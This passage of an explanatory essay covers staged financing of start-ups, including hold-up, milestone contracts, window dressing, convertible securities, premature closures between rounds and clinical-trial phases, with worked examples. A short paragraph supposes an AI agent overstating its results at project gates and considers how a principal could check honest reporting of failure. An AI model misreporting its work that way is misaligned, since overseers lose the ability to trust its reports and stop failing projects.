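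In their main regression, competition and cost had statistically significant effects on the number of rounds, but neither kind of risk from the founders did. Each extra point on the competition measure was associated with about 19% more rounds, and each extra point on the cost measure with about 15% fewer. Their explanation is that staging lets investors pass some outside risks back to the founder. If a regulator rejects the product or a recession wipes out demand, the investor can stop funding the company, even though the founder did nothing wrong.

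Witt and Brachtendorf's conclusion that principal-agent theory failed to explain staging in their sample is too strong. They estimated that each additional point on their measure of conflicts of interest was associated with about 12% more rounds. With only 72 companies in the regression, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% fewer rounds to 34% more. The effect of conflicts of interest could therefore be larger than the one they found for competition.

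The answers came from the companies, three-quarters of them from founders. Founders may not be the best judges of whether their goals conflict with their investors', and some had to remember conditions from up to eight years earlier. Two-thirds of the companies were founded in 1999 or 2000, so many of them were probably still raising money when they replied. The regression did not control for company age.

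The finding on cost is more convincing because it makes sense under any theory. If a gate takes three months of a manager's time, the parties will want fewer gates, even if more frequent ones would catch bad projects sooner.

### The founder's threat to leave

In all these explanations, investors stage their funding because something about the company is uncertain or hidden. *Staged Financing* (Neher 1999) argues that investors would have reason to do so even if they could see everything, because a founder cannot credibly promise not to renegotiate once the investor's money is sunk.

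In a simple example, a project costs 100 and will certainly be worth 160 if the founder completes it. Nothing can be learned along the way, so the option to abandon has no value. The investor pays the full 100 on the first day, and the founder spends it on materials that are useless to anyone else. She then threatens to leave unless the investor accepts a smaller share. The investor would have nothing without her, so they bargain over the whole 160. If they split it evenly, the investor gets 80 after paying 100. An investor who expects this will refuse to fund the project, even though it would create 60 of value.

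Now suppose the investor pays 50 first, and pays the other 50 only after the founder has built a half-finished product that someone else would buy for 50. The founder can still threaten to leave once the second payment is spent, but the investor could then sell the half-finished product.

| | 100 on the first day | 50, then 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the investor can recover without the founder | 0 | 50 |
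| Gain from staying together | 160 | 110 |
| Investor's half of that gain | 80 | 55 |
| Investor receives in total | 80 | 105 |
| Investor's profit after paying 100 | −20 | 5 |

The founder gains nothing by making her threat earlier. Just after the first payment, the investor has nothing to fall back on, but finishing the product still requires another 50, so the two would be dividing 160 − 50 = 110. An even split gives the investor 55, the same as the 105 − 50 = 55 it already expects to get later, net of the second payment.

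In Neher's terms, early rounds create collateral that supports later ones. Bienz and Hirsch describe the founder's skill as gradually becoming embodied in the company. Her knowledge becomes designs, code or a working machine that another team could take over, and each step weakens her threat to leave.

The remedy depends on how much of the work has value without her. In this example, the half-finished product must be worth at least 40 to someone else. If it sold for only 30, the investor would get 30 + 65 = 95 and would again refuse. Smirnov and Wait (2007) extended the theory in *Staged Financing with a Variable Return* and found that some profitable projects still do not go ahead, even when the parties stage the investment and the entrepreneur has some money of her own.

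Neher's argument suggests that an investor worried about hold-up would want a stage to end when the founder has produced something that others can use. An investor who cares mainly about the option to abandon would instead want it to end when the investor has learned the most. These points can differ, because an investor might learn a great deal from a laboratory test that produces nothing to sell.

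### The investor's threat to stop paying

Rounds also expose the founder to hold-up, since the investor can demand a larger share at the next gate.

A founder who expects the investor to demand a larger share later may work less now. Suppose some extra work takes effort she values at 10 and would add 40 to the value of the company. If she expects to own 40% at the end, the work is worth 16 to her and she does it. If she expects the investor to cut her share to 20%, it is worth only 8, so she doesn't do it, and the company ends up worth 40 less than it could have been.

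Theory does not settle whether founders work more or less under staging. Bienz and Hirsch describe some models in which the threat of closure makes the founder work harder, and others in which the fear of exploitation makes the founder work less. Fluck and colleagues modeled the option to abandon and the founder's effort together, and solved the model numerically because the combination was too complicated to solve with a formula.

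Their company needs one investment now and another at a later date, after which the owners sell it or take it public. The payoff is

P = f₀ × f₁ × V.

V is the company's potential value, which nobody knows in advance. The factors f₀ and f₁ measure how much of that potential the founder's effort achieves in each period. Both lie between 0 and 1, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Because the factors are multiplied together, idleness in either period ruins the company. The founder bears the cost of her effort and receives only her share of P.

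One of their examples has two investments of 50 and an expected potential value of 150. They compared the project's net value after all investment and effort costs.

| Who pays, and when | Net value of the project |
| --- | --- |
| The founder, from her own pocket | 37.90 |
| One investor, with all the money at the start | 26.89 |
| One investor, in two rounds, setting the terms of each | 16.47 |

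When one investor controls both rounds, the project loses more than half its potential net value. The founder's early effort falls by about half, and her own gain falls by more than 90%. The investor also sets the bar for continuing almost 30% higher than a founder using her own money would. As a result, the investor stops funding some companies that would have been worth finishing with a fully motivated founder.

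If the investor pays everything at the start, the founder makes the opposite mistake of continuing when she should stop, because she no longer benefits from saving the second 50. In this example, that mistake costs less than the lost effort, so both the investor and the founder are better off if the investor gives up its right to stop funding.

The result depends on how much money the investor can hold back. With two equal payments, paying upfront was better unless uncertainty was extremely high. When the investor paid 10 first and 90 later, paying upfront was better only if uncertainty was fairly low. This is reassuring for the opening section's project, which costs 10 to test and 90 to complete, because a cheap early stage preserves most of the option's value.

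The model may favor upfront payment too much. It fixes the shares at the start and does not let the founder reopen the deal, so it leaves out the threat that Neher worried about. Fluck and colleagues also say their all-powerful investor is a benchmark, not a realistic description. But they checked their main results over a wide range of inputs. The basic conflict is that an investor who can stop a project for good reasons can also threaten to stop it without one, and this does not depend on the exact numbers.

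### Bringing in new investors to set the price

The simplest remedy, a promise from the investor of generous terms later, is hard to enforce because the terms should depend on how hard the founder worked and what the company could become, and a court can verify neither. By the next round, the founder has already put in her early effort, so the investor has a reason to take a larger share than it would have wanted to promise at the start, although it will leave her enough to keep her working.

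Fluck and colleagues propose that the first investor commit at the start to *syndicate* the later round, which means bringing in other investors and letting them set the price. These investors don't yet own any of the company, and if they have to compete for a place in the round, they will accept a smaller stake for the same money than a lone investor would demand. The founder expects to keep more of the company, so she works harder from the beginning.

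In the model, staging with this commitment always created more value than paying everything upfront. The first investor ended up with a smaller share than if it had set the terms itself, but it still gained because the company was worth more. Simply switching from shares to loans did not solve the problem, since a lone investor could demand a high interest rate instead of a large stake.

A commitment to syndicate works only if the newcomers are independent and know enough to judge the company. Venture capitalists often invite firms they have worked with before, and some researchers suggest that they return favours by letting one another into promising deals. The first investor also knows more about the company than the newcomers do, and may want to exaggerate its value so that the newcomers overpay.

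Admati and Pfleiderer had earlier proposed making the first investor buy the same fraction of the new round as it already owns of the company. An investor that owns 20% of the company and buys 20% of the new shares gains nothing from an inflated price, because it loses as much on the new shares as it gains on the old ones. But Fluck and colleagues found that this rule fails when the founder's effort matters. An inflated price leaves the founder with a larger stake, so she works harder, and the first investor shares in the result. In some cases, they could restore honest reporting by requiring the first investor to buy a larger fraction when it reported a higher value.

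How often investors exploit founders is less clear. In the model, if investors fully control later rounds, the founder's share shrinks as the company becomes more valuable. Fluck and colleagues acknowledge that in the American contracts Kaplan and Strömberg studied, founders instead get a larger share of the payoff when the company succeeds. Broughman and Fried looked at 90 later rounds at 45 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004. Rounds funded by existing investors had lower valuations, as the hold-up theory predicts, but they also gave those investors lower returns. An investor exploiting a founder should earn more, so Broughman and Fried think these rounds were mostly rescues of companies that nobody else wanted to fund.

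That evidence suggests outright exploitation is uncommon, at least among companies that survive long enough to be bought. It is less informative about founders who expected bad terms and never started a company. Exploitation may be uncommon because the safeguards work, whether those are outside investors, the venture capitalist's reputation or conditions set in the first contract.

Founders can also protect themselves by controlling what the investor learns. Azarmsa and Cong (2019), in *Persuasion in Relationship Finance*, model an entrepreneur who decides what information to produce between rounds. This reduces the profit that the existing investor can make from its bargaining position. But the investor anticipates the smaller profit and is less willing to fund the first round, so some good projects never get funded.

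## Start-up contracts with milestones written in advance

A founder who fears bad terms at the next round can ask for milestone financing in the first contract. Bienz and Hirsch point out that if the company then misses a milestone, it gets no more money unless the two sides negotiate new terms. A milestone contract therefore protects only founders who reach their targets. Those who miss, even narrowly, have to negotiate as they would in round financing, and they also have to explain the missed milestone.

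### German contracts from 1991 to 2004

Bienz and Hirsch had unusually good data on the contracts that investors and founders sign. Investors who wanted support from KfW, Germany's largest promotional bank, had to submit their term sheets, business plans and shareholder agreements. Bienz and Hirsch estimate that KfW supported about 60% of German venture capital deals in the period. They drew a random sample of 300 companies from KfW's files and could use 290, which had raised money in 464 rounds. The median round was €1.3 million.

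They counted a round as milestone financing if at least 20% of the money depended on results set in advance. They counted it as round financing if another round followed, or if the investor's papers showed that the money would run out before the company broke even. They classed a contract that met both tests as a mix. The figures may overstate round financing, because some later rounds were probably unexpected.

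Investors staged 70% of the rounds for which there was enough information. The last three columns of the table divide up those staged rounds.

| Period | Rounds that were staged | Pure rounds | Mixes | Pure milestones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1998 | 72% | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| 1998–2000 | 66% | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| After 2000 | 76% | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Whole sample | 70% | 59% | 24% | 17% |

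Only 6 of 44 staged rounds included milestones before 1998, but more than half did after 2000. The venture capital boom had ended by then, so founders had fewer sources of money and more reason to want the terms in writing. But investors had also gained bargaining power and had no obvious reason to give up the chance to renegotiate. They may instead have learned to write better contracts. Bienz and Walz (2006), in *Evolution of Decision and Control Rights in Venture Capital Contracts*, used the same German data and found that investors gradually adopted the control rights common in American contracts, even after allowing for changes in bargaining power.

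The milestones in the contracts varied with the age of the company. Product milestones, such as a finished prototype or a satisfactory test, were about 27 percentage points more likely when product development was just starting. Financial milestones, such as minimum sales, were more common once a company had customers. Other milestones were specific to the firm, such as hiring a certain type of manager. Many contracts combined several kinds.

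### When the parties choose milestones

Bienz and Hirsch found that pure milestone contracts were more common, relative to pure rounds, among companies that already had a finished product and revenue, and where investors had more hard information, such as audited accounts. This makes sense if the main obstacle to writing milestones in advance is predicting how the company will develop. A company with customers can set sales targets for the next three years, but one that has just begun to design its product may be unable to say what it will be selling.

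Companies at that early point made up 41% of the contracts that mixed milestones with rounds, compared with 18% of the pure milestone contracts and 18% of the pure rounds. In a mix, the parties can write milestones for as far ahead as they can see and negotiate the rest when they know more.

The founder's access to other funding also seemed to matter. About 43% of companies with pure milestone contracts had money from a bank, a business angel or more than one venture capital firm, compared with 57% of those with pure rounds. The difference persisted in every regression comparing the two forms. Bienz and Hirsch conclude that founders with no other source of funding need milestones most, because the existing investor could otherwise dictate the terms of the next round.

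That conclusion is less secure than the one about foresight. Their measure of outside money included money from venture capitalists investing alongside the main one, and when they left those partners out, hardly any results remained statistically significant. The parties also decide, as part of the same deal, whether to bring in partners. The finding may mean only that partners and milestones are substitutes, which would fit the argument by Fluck and colleagues that syndication protects the founder.

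Milestones reduce flexibility for both the investor and the founder, even when the parties can write them in advance. If a company completes its prototype a month after a rival launches something better, an investor using rounds can stop, but one who promised a tranche for the prototype has to pay. If the founder discovers halfway through that customers want a different product, her funding still depends on finishing the original one.

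Milestones can also help when a founder and an investor disagree about the company's prospects, an advantage that Bienz and Hirsch take from a model by Cuny and Talmor. For example, the founder may think she has a 90% chance of reaching a target, while the investor thinks the chance is 50%. They would struggle to agree on what the company is worth today, but both may be happy to make later funding depend on reaching the target.

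### A price for delivery

*Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) makes the theoretical case for fixing terms early. In its model, a buyer and a seller must invest before they trade and may renegotiate afterwards. The paper's solution is an *option contract*, which lets the seller decide whether to deliver and makes the buyer's payment depend on whether the seller does.

Suppose a manufacturer would gain 100 from a custom machine. A machine maker can build it for 60, or for 20 if it first spends 30 on tools that have no other use. The tools save 40, so the maker should buy them. But if the two firms agree on a price only after the maker has bought the tools, and split the gain from trading evenly, the maker gets only 20 of the 40 saved, which does not cover the 30 it spent.

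Under an option contract, the manufacturer must pay 75 if the maker delivers and nothing otherwise. The maker now keeps the whole saving.

| | Price agreed after the investment | 75 on delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker's profit without the tools | 20 | 15 |
| Maker's profit with the tools | 10 | 25 |
| What the maker does | Skips the tools | Buys the tools |
| Manufacturer's profit | 20 | 25 |

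The manufacturer might still threaten to refuse the machine unless the price comes down. The threat won't work if the machine's maker can deliver it anyway and a court will enforce the 75. Nöldeke and Schmidt's result therefore depends on courts being able to verify delivery. In the Hart and Moore model they started from, a court could not tell which side had refused to trade, so the buyer could block the deal without penalty.

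The price also has to be right. At a price of 45, the maker would lose 5 by buying the tools, so it would not buy them. *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005), a set of lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, explains that if the price is too high, the seller invests too much, because lower costs increase its profit even when the product is not worth making.

Bienz and Hirsch regard milestone financing as very similar to this contract. The founder can choose whether to work towards the milestone, and the investor must pay if she reaches it. The comparison is imperfect because a founder can work hard and still miss the milestone. A court can also verify that a prototype exists much more easily than it can verify that the prototype is any good.

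Option contracts have some experimental support. In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz ran a laboratory experiment with 490 participants in which one side's investment directly benefited the other. Option contracts improved the incentive to invest compared with no contract, although standard theory predicts that contracts are useless in that situation if the parties can renegotiate.

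### Money and control in American contracts

American investors also hold money back within a round. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, examined 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms, nearly all of them American, made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The investors committed an average of $6.8 million per round and paid out $5.2 million when the round closed, holding back roughly a quarter. The gap was especially large in a company's first round.

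It is harder to say how much of this money depended on milestones. Wang and Wang (2007), in *Convertibles and Milestones in Staged Financing*, cite Kaplan and Strömberg as finding that about 73% of financings included some type of contingency, and infer that later instalments generally depended on milestones. But Kaplan and Strömberg also counted conditions on other things, such as the founder's shares and voting rights, so the proportion of contracts with milestone payments was probably lower.

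If a company did badly, the investors typically gained full control of it. If it did better, the founder kept or gained more control, and if it did very well, the investors gave up most of their control but kept their share of the profits. A founder who missed a target could therefore lose her say in the company as well as the next payment.

Investors who had a majority of the votes and board seats were also more likely to tie the release of funds to performance, so they used milestones alongside control rather than in place of it. This suggests that even sophisticated investors do not expect written targets to cover everything. Kaplan and Strömberg already knew the 14 investment firms in the sample, which were probably better than average, so less experienced investors may write simpler contracts.

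### Making the company look good at the gate

When funding depends on a result, the founder has a reason to produce it by any available means. A company that needs €1 million of sales by December can offer steep discounts to customers who would have bought in January. Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, gives such discounts as an example of window dressing, along with promotions that inflate user numbers and flattering definitions of metrics.

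Written milestones may make the problem worse, since the founder knows the target years ahead and the investor must pay if she hits it. But the incentive to improve short-term numbers also exists under round financing. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, modeled an investor who can abandon a project after seeing early results. To avoid this, the founder improves the short-term numbers before the investor decides. An earlier version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), concludes that she will always do so if the investor holds an ordinary mix of debt and shares.

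Their remedy is a *convertible security*, such as a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. When the numbers are good, the investor is more likely to continue funding the company, but also more likely to convert and take a large part of it. With the right conversion terms, the founder no longer gains from inflating the numbers.

In a simplified example, a good company has an 80% chance of being worth 100, and a poor one has a 10% chance. Otherwise, they are worth nothing. The next stage costs 25, so the investor should stop if the company is poor. The founder can make a poor company look good, but the effort is as bad for her as losing 2.

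If the investor holds a plain loan of 50, the founder keeps 50 when the company succeeds. A poor company has a 10% chance of success, so she expects 5 from continuing. That is more than the 2 she loses in effort by making the numbers look better, so she does it, and the investor spends 25 on a company and can expect only 5 back.

If the investor can exchange the loan for 85% of the shares, it will do so after good numbers, because 85 is more than 50. The founder of a poor company then expects only 10% of 15, or 1.5, from continuing, so window dressing is no longer worthwhile.

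### The cost of taking away the founder's shares

Convertibles have a drawback that Cornelli and Yosha's model does not include. Laux argues that diluting the founder after good news also gives her less reason to work for it. He instead proposes paying founders who leave. In his model, investors replace a weak founder with a professional manager, though he extends the argument to investors deciding whether to fund another stage.

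In the example, extra work in the first stage costs the founder 10 and might increase the chance of a good company from 20% to 70%. The table shows what she expects to receive under three contracts, after subtracting the cost of any window dressing but not the cost of the extra work.

| Contract | Poor company, dressed up | Poor company, honest numbers | Good company | Gain from the extra work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
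| Plain loan | 3 | 0 | 40 | 18.5 |
| Convertible loan | −0.5 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Plain loan, plus 4 if the investor stops | 3 | 4 | 40 | 18 |

The convertible loan stops the window dressing, but the founder no longer does the extra work, because it would gain her 6 and cost her 10. Changing the conversion terms can't solve both problems, because she has to keep less than 20% of the shares to be honest about a poor company and more than about 26% to do the extra work. The exit payment solves both, and the investor pays only 4 to avoid an expected loss of 20.

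Laux finds that founders with little money of their own may be unable to offer investors an adequate return and still keep a large enough exit payment for themselves. They can then raise money only under contracts that lead to some manipulation. He expects this problem to be worse in fields such as biotechnology and AI, where outsiders have trouble judging the numbers and investors would most want a reliable gate.

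There is little evidence that convertibles prevent window dressing in practice. Kaplan and Strömberg found some form of convertible preferred stock in 204 of their 213 rounds, but in 82 of those, investors held a version that generally pays back their money and also gives them shares. Because investors don't have to choose between the two, this version works much like the ordinary mixture that Cornelli and Yosha warned about. In Bienz and Hirsch's German sample, investors used convertibles in only 8% of rounds, although they staged most of their funding.

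In the model in *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing* (Yung, 2019), staging can lead to either more or less manipulation than paying everything upfront. Manipulation in early rounds also tends to persist, so an investor who accepts inflated numbers at one gate may have to deal with them again at the next.

### An agent with nothing to dilute

A convertible security discourages window dressing because conversion would reduce the agent's share of the final value. Many agents have no such share. A contractor who earns 8 for each stage and can pass the gate with window dressing that costs 2 gains 6 by doing so, whether or not the investor can convert a loan into shares.

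Laux's model helps to show what would. The probability that a founder who lacks the necessary skills still produces good numbers is

m = (1 − a)(B + Yₗ − Yᵣ) ÷ k.

Here a is the probability that the founder has the skills, and B is the value she places on staying in charge. Yₗ is her pay if she stays and the company does badly, Yᵣ is her exit payment, and k measures how costly it is to manipulate the numbers. The formula applies as long as Yᵣ is at most B + Yₗ.

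In effect, m is the false-pass rate. The opening section treated this rate as a fixed property of the test, but in Laux's model it depends on the agent's incentives. The founder's reward for success does not appear in the formula because a founder without the skills never succeeds in this model. She manipulates the numbers to keep her position, and an agent with no shares can have the same motive.

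If a is 20%, B and k are both 10, and the other two terms are zero, the false-pass rate is 80%. An exit payment of 7.5 reduces it to 20%, as does making manipulation four times as costly. In the opening section's project, the staged plan lost money at a false-pass rate of 80% but was well worth having at 20%.

A principal could offer an employee or contractor a bonus for reporting early that a project should stop. It is less clear what exit payment would work for an AI agent, which owns no shares and may overstate its results for reasons unrelated to money. During training, the principal could reward the agent for reporting failure accurately, but would still have to find out whether it had learned to report failure honestly.

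The principal can make a milestone harder to manipulate without knowing what the agent wants. The contract has to name the result in advance, but the principal can run the test rather than leave it to the agent, choose the test cases after the work is finished, or count only sales that customers have paid for and not returned.

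## Viable start-ups that run out of money between rounds

Window dressing leads investors to continue projects they should have stopped. Staging can also end worthwhile projects too early, because a start-up may run out of money before it finds its next investor. These closures are hard to count, since nobody sees what a closed company would have done with more money. *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) uses a model of the American venture capital market to estimate that about 40% of start-ups that first raised venture capital between 2005 and 2015 close while continuing is still worthwhile.

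### The search for the next investor

In Parry's model, a founder spends money steadily on a project until it succeeds or fails, at a time nobody can predict. The founder learns the result first. She reports success at once because she wants her share of the payoff, but she hides failure because she enjoys running the company.

Investors pay in tranches, and when one runs out the start-up has to find a new investor. New investors can tell whether a project has already failed, so failed companies close at this point. But a company whose project is still viable also closes if it can't find an investor in time.

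Short tranches limit spending on hidden failures, but they make viable companies search for funding more often. When money is hard to find, founders and investors agree on longer tranches. Parry cites the venture capital firm Sequoia, which in 2008 advised its companies to "raise as much as possible".

Parry estimated the model from the records of 11,030 companies and 33,158 rounds. The average start-up needs about eight years of funding, at roughly $4 million a year in the first half and $16 million a year in the second. Each time its money runs out, a viable company risks closing before it finds more. In the early stage, the search lasts about four months and the risk is 20%. In the late stage, the search lasts about two months and the risk is 10%.

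| What eventually happens | Share of funded start-ups |
| --- | --- |
| The company grows independently, for example by going public | 4.9% |
| Another company buys it before its project is complete | 24.5% |
| It closes after its project has failed | 29.8% |
| It closes while searching for early-stage money | 25.7% |
| It closes while searching for late-stage money | 15.1% |

The last two rows add up to the 40%. These companies had positive expected value, but many would still have failed with more money. If founders could pay for their projects themselves, the share of start-ups with a successful exit, meaning a sale or independent growth, would rise from about 30% to 50%. That increase of 20 percentage points is half of the 40%, so about half of the companies that closed too early would have had a successful exit.

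Most of this loss occurs because failure is hidden. If the contract could end funding as soon as the project failed, investors could safely promise money until there was a result. Parry's figures imply that successful exits would then reach about 46%, even though start-ups would still have to search for an investor at both stages of development.

At any time, 12% of funded start-ups should already have closed, while 23% of viable ones are looking for money. Investors could reduce the 12% by making each tranche cover a shorter period, but more viable start-ups would then be looking for money.

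### What funding records can reveal

Funding records usually show the date and size of each round and whether the company had a successful exit. They rarely show when or why a company closed, so Parry inferred the causes from the pattern of rounds. Funded start-ups should raise many rounds close together if hidden failure is the main problem, but fewer rounds, further apart, if money is scarce. The time to exit, the rate of spending and the value at exit help to identify the length, cost and payoff of the projects.

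Parry proved that six such averages exactly determine the six main inputs of a simple version of the model. The full version adds a second stage and acquisitions, and Parry fitted it to 15 statistics by simulation, without a comparable proof.

Parry concluded that money was harder for start-ups to find in Britain than in the United States. British start-ups raised an average of 2.1 rounds in their first seven years, compared with 3.0 for American ones, and the gaps between rounds were longer (17.5 months against 13.9). If British projects had been riskier, rounds would have been more frequent. Better projects could explain the longer gaps, but then more of them should have succeeded, and other companies bought only 9% of British start-ups within seven years, compared with 18% of American ones. An estimated 43% of early-stage searches for funding in Britain end with the start-up closing.

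The model closely reproduces the shares of American start-ups that grew independently or were sold within seven years, although Parry did not use those shares to fit it. It underestimates the share that raised only one round, which was 33% in the data but 26% in the simulation.

The 40% estimate depends heavily on the assumption, which these checks do not test, that within each stage a project either fails completely or stays exactly as promising as when the stage began. Real projects often produce mixed results, and an investor who refuses more money after two disappointing years may be right. The model has no category for a project that has gradually become not worth continuing, so it would tend to count such a closure as premature. Parry also treated all start-ups as identical when they first raise money, so a weak company that investors sensibly avoid can look like an average one that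 was unlucky. The true share of mistaken closures is therefore probably below 40%, though the records cannot show by how much.

Parry got similar estimates of how hard it was to find money when using only companies first funded by 2010 and when following those companies for twelve years, but both checks relied on the same assumption about how projects fail.

### Why funding stops early when success is slow

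Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, modeled the gradual bad news that Parry left out. In their model, a good project has a chance *p* of succeeding in each period that it receives full funding, and a bad project never succeeds. Nobody knows which kind it is. If α is the current probability that the project is good, then after a funded period without success it falls to

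α′ = α(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − α*p*).

Success pays R, and each period costs c*p*. Another period is worth funding if its expected payoff covers its cost, so α*p*R ≥ c*p*, or

α ≥ c ÷ R.

But the founder could secretly keep the money. To make her spend it on the project, her share of the expected payoff must be worth at least the c*p* she could take. The investor also needs to get c*p* back. If the investor commits to only one period at a time, funding can continue only if the payoff covers both amounts:

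α ≥ 2c ÷ R.

Funding therefore stops when the project is still twice as likely to be good as it would be at the efficient stopping point.

Suppose success pays 100, each period costs 2, and a good project has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, so c is 20. If the project starts with a 50% chance of being good, it is worth funding until that chance drops below 20%, which takes 14 periods without success. The investor stops once the chance drops below 40%, which takes at most four periods. A good project has a 77% chance of succeeding within 14 periods but only a 34% chance within four.

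A longer contract can help because the investor can take a larger share of early successes in return for accepting losses later. But it also gives the founder more reason to delay. If she keeps this period's money instead of testing the project, the investor sees another period without success and becomes more pessimistic. She knows the project wasn't tested, so she is as optimistic as before and can try again next period. Because she can delay, she needs a larger share to work now, which may leave too little for the investor. Even the best long contract may therefore end too early.

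Bergemann and Hege suggest, as a partial remedy, requiring the founder to produce an intermediate result before receiving more money, which leaves the founder less to gain from delay. They also found that when monitoring is expensive, the investor should monitor near the end of the project, because this also reduces what the founder gains by delaying earlier.

*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) presents a later model in which watching how founders spend the money does not solve the problem. It compares an investor who cannot see the spending with one who can see it but cannot prove misuse in court. Funding stops too early in both cases, but the investor who can see the spending funds the project less overall. If this investor sees the founder take the money, the investor knows that the project is untested and still worth funding, and so has a reason to pay again. An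 investor who cannot see the spending becomes more pessimistic and eventually stops, so the founder can't delay forever.

The prospect of endless renewal can slow down even a project that is certain to be good. In Bergemann and Hege's model, such a project gets uninterrupted funding only if

R ≥ 2c + cλ ÷ r,

where λ is the rate of success per year under full funding and r is the annual discount rate. The last term is the value of taking the investor's money every year forever. With c = 20, λ = 0.4 and r = 10%, the payoff must be at least 120. The project spends 8 a year and takes 2.5 years on average, so its expected cost is only 20 before discounting. Yet if success pays 100, the investor funds it only 75% of the time.

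Parry's estimate of 46% successful exits assumes that the contract can stop funding when failure occurs. Seeing what the founder does may not help if the contract doesn't let the investor act on it, or if the investor cannot resist funding the project again.

### When investors doubt the next investor

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) defines financing risk as the risk that future investors will not fund a company even though its prospects have not changed. A first investor who expects this may refuse to invest. These fears can be self-fulfilling, since each investment may be worth little unless another investor follows.

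The first investor could protect the company by paying more upfront, but that would weaken the investor's option to abandon it. The option is worth more for novel projects, which are more likely to produce bad news. In the example below, the first stage costs 10 and the second costs 20. If the investor pays the full 30 at the start, the founder spends all of it, even after bad news.

| | Ordinary project | Novel project |
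| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of good news after the first stage | 50% | 10% |
| Payoff from the second stage after good news | 70 | 270 |
| Value if the next investor is certain to pay after good news | 15 | 15 |
| Value if the next investor has a 30% chance of paying | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Value if the first investor pays all 30 | 5 | −3 |

The ordinary project and the novel one are equally valuable when later money is certain. When it is doubtful, the investor can still fund the ordinary project by paying for everything upfront, but neither upfront nor staged funding works for the novel one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore argue that financing risk makes investors choose less innovative companies, and that very novel technologies may need a booming market to get started. In earlier work, they found that start-ups funded in booms failed more often but were worth more and patented more when they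 succeeded. This fits the theory, since later money is easier to find in a boom.

More patient investors may not solve the problem either. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* that investors who tolerate early failure choose less radical projects, because the most experimental ones cannot generate enough to compensate investors for that patience.

### Long projects and the length of a stage

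Long projects are especially likely to run out of money between rounds because they usually have to raise more of them. A buyer can rescue a company that is short of money. Parry estimated that late-stage American start-ups accept half of acquisition offers while searching for funds, compared with 41% when they have money. But science-based companies, whose projects tend to take longer, also have fewer potential buyers.

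Parry estimated how hidden failure and the difficulty of finding money affect what investors fund by letting projects differ in length and in how often buyers appeared, then removing both problems. The share of venture-backed start-ups in software and internet services fell from 61% to 53%, and biotechnology, medicine and semiconductors gained those eight percentage points. This estimate is rougher than those for the whole market because Parry kept other features, such as the cost of development, the same across sectors.

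The simple version of Parry's model also shows how the length of a tranche affects both kinds of mistake. Let T be the average time a tranche would last, D the average time a fully funded project takes to produce a result, *s* the chance that a search ends in closure, and *p* the project's chance of success. The share of viable funded companies that will close before they have a result is

*s* ÷ (*s* + T/D),

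and the share of funded companies whose projects have already failed is

(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* + D/T).

The table uses *s* = 20%, as in Parry's early-stage estimate, and *p* = 50%.

| Average length of a tranche | Four-year project: viable companies lost | Four-year project: funded companies already failed | Eight-year project: viable companies lost | Eight-year project: funded companies already failed |
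| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 62% | 6% | 76% | 3% |
| 1 year | 44% | 11% | 62% | 6% |
| 2 years | 29% | 20% | 44% | 11% |
| 4 years | 17% | 33% | 29% | 20% |

Shorter tranches reduce the money wasted on hidden failures, but they also cause more viable companies to close. Both formulas depend only on the ratio of tranche length to project length, so an eight-year project with two-year tranches does as well as a four-year project with one-year tranches. A principal who uses one-year tranches for every project will therefore lose far more of the good long projects than of the good short ones. In Parry's model, investors give longer tranches to longer projects of equal quality, but usually not long enough to keep the number of rounds the same.

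The principal can also make it easier to get money for the next stage. If the chance that a search ends in closure falls from 20% to 5%, a four-year project with one-year tranches loses 17% of viable companies, the same as with four-year tranches, but 11% of funded companies have already failed, instead of 33%. A large company or government agency could do this by reserving money for later stages, if it is still willing to withhold that money when a project fails.

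## Drug development by clinical phase

A large drug company can usually pay for its next trial from sales of its existing drugs, so it seldom has to raise money between stages as a start-up does. Its main problem is that most of the drugs it tests will fail and the last trials cost the most, so it wants to find the failures early.

### Three phases of trials

In the United States, a company must test a new drug on people in three phases before it can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004), a study of cancer drugs, describes these phases. Phase I typically involves fewer than 30 people and mainly tests safety. For most diseases the subjects are healthy, but cancer trials use patients. Phase II tests both safety and effectiveness on up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III may involve thousands. The study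 cites estimates, based on large companies' trials in the 1980s and 1990s, that the three phases cost an average of $15.2 million, $23.5 million and $86.3 million respectively, in 2000 dollars.

These stages limit harm to people as well as spending, because thousands of people take a drug only after it has passed two smaller trials. If the three trials involve 30, 300 and 3,000 people, then at recent failure rates a company will test each drug on an average of about 570 people, rather than all 3,330.

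The company cannot approve its own drug, so it is hard to win final approval by making weak results look better. But the company does decide whether to pay for each new phase. Guedj and Scharfstein note that trial results are often hard to interpret and that reasonable people disagree about them. A company may also stop developing a drug that works because its market is too small to justify the next trial. The published "success rates" for each phase therefore measure how often companies continued development.

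### What stopping early saves

Figures on how often drugs advance through clinical trials usually come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database. Thomas and colleagues (2021) used it to estimate that between 2011 and 2020 about 52% of drugs advanced from Phase I, 29% from Phase II and 58% from Phase III, and that regulators approved 91% of those submitted. Together, these rates imply that a drug entering Phase I had a 7.9% chance of approval, which Bonatti and colleagues cite as evidence of how often such projects fail. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, updated the figures for 2014 to 2023 using 10,954 development programmes, each for one drug and one disease, and found that the chance of approval had fallen to 6.7%.

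The table applies the newer rates to a drug with illustrative costs.

| Step | Cost | Chance of getting through | Chance of reaching the step | Expected spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
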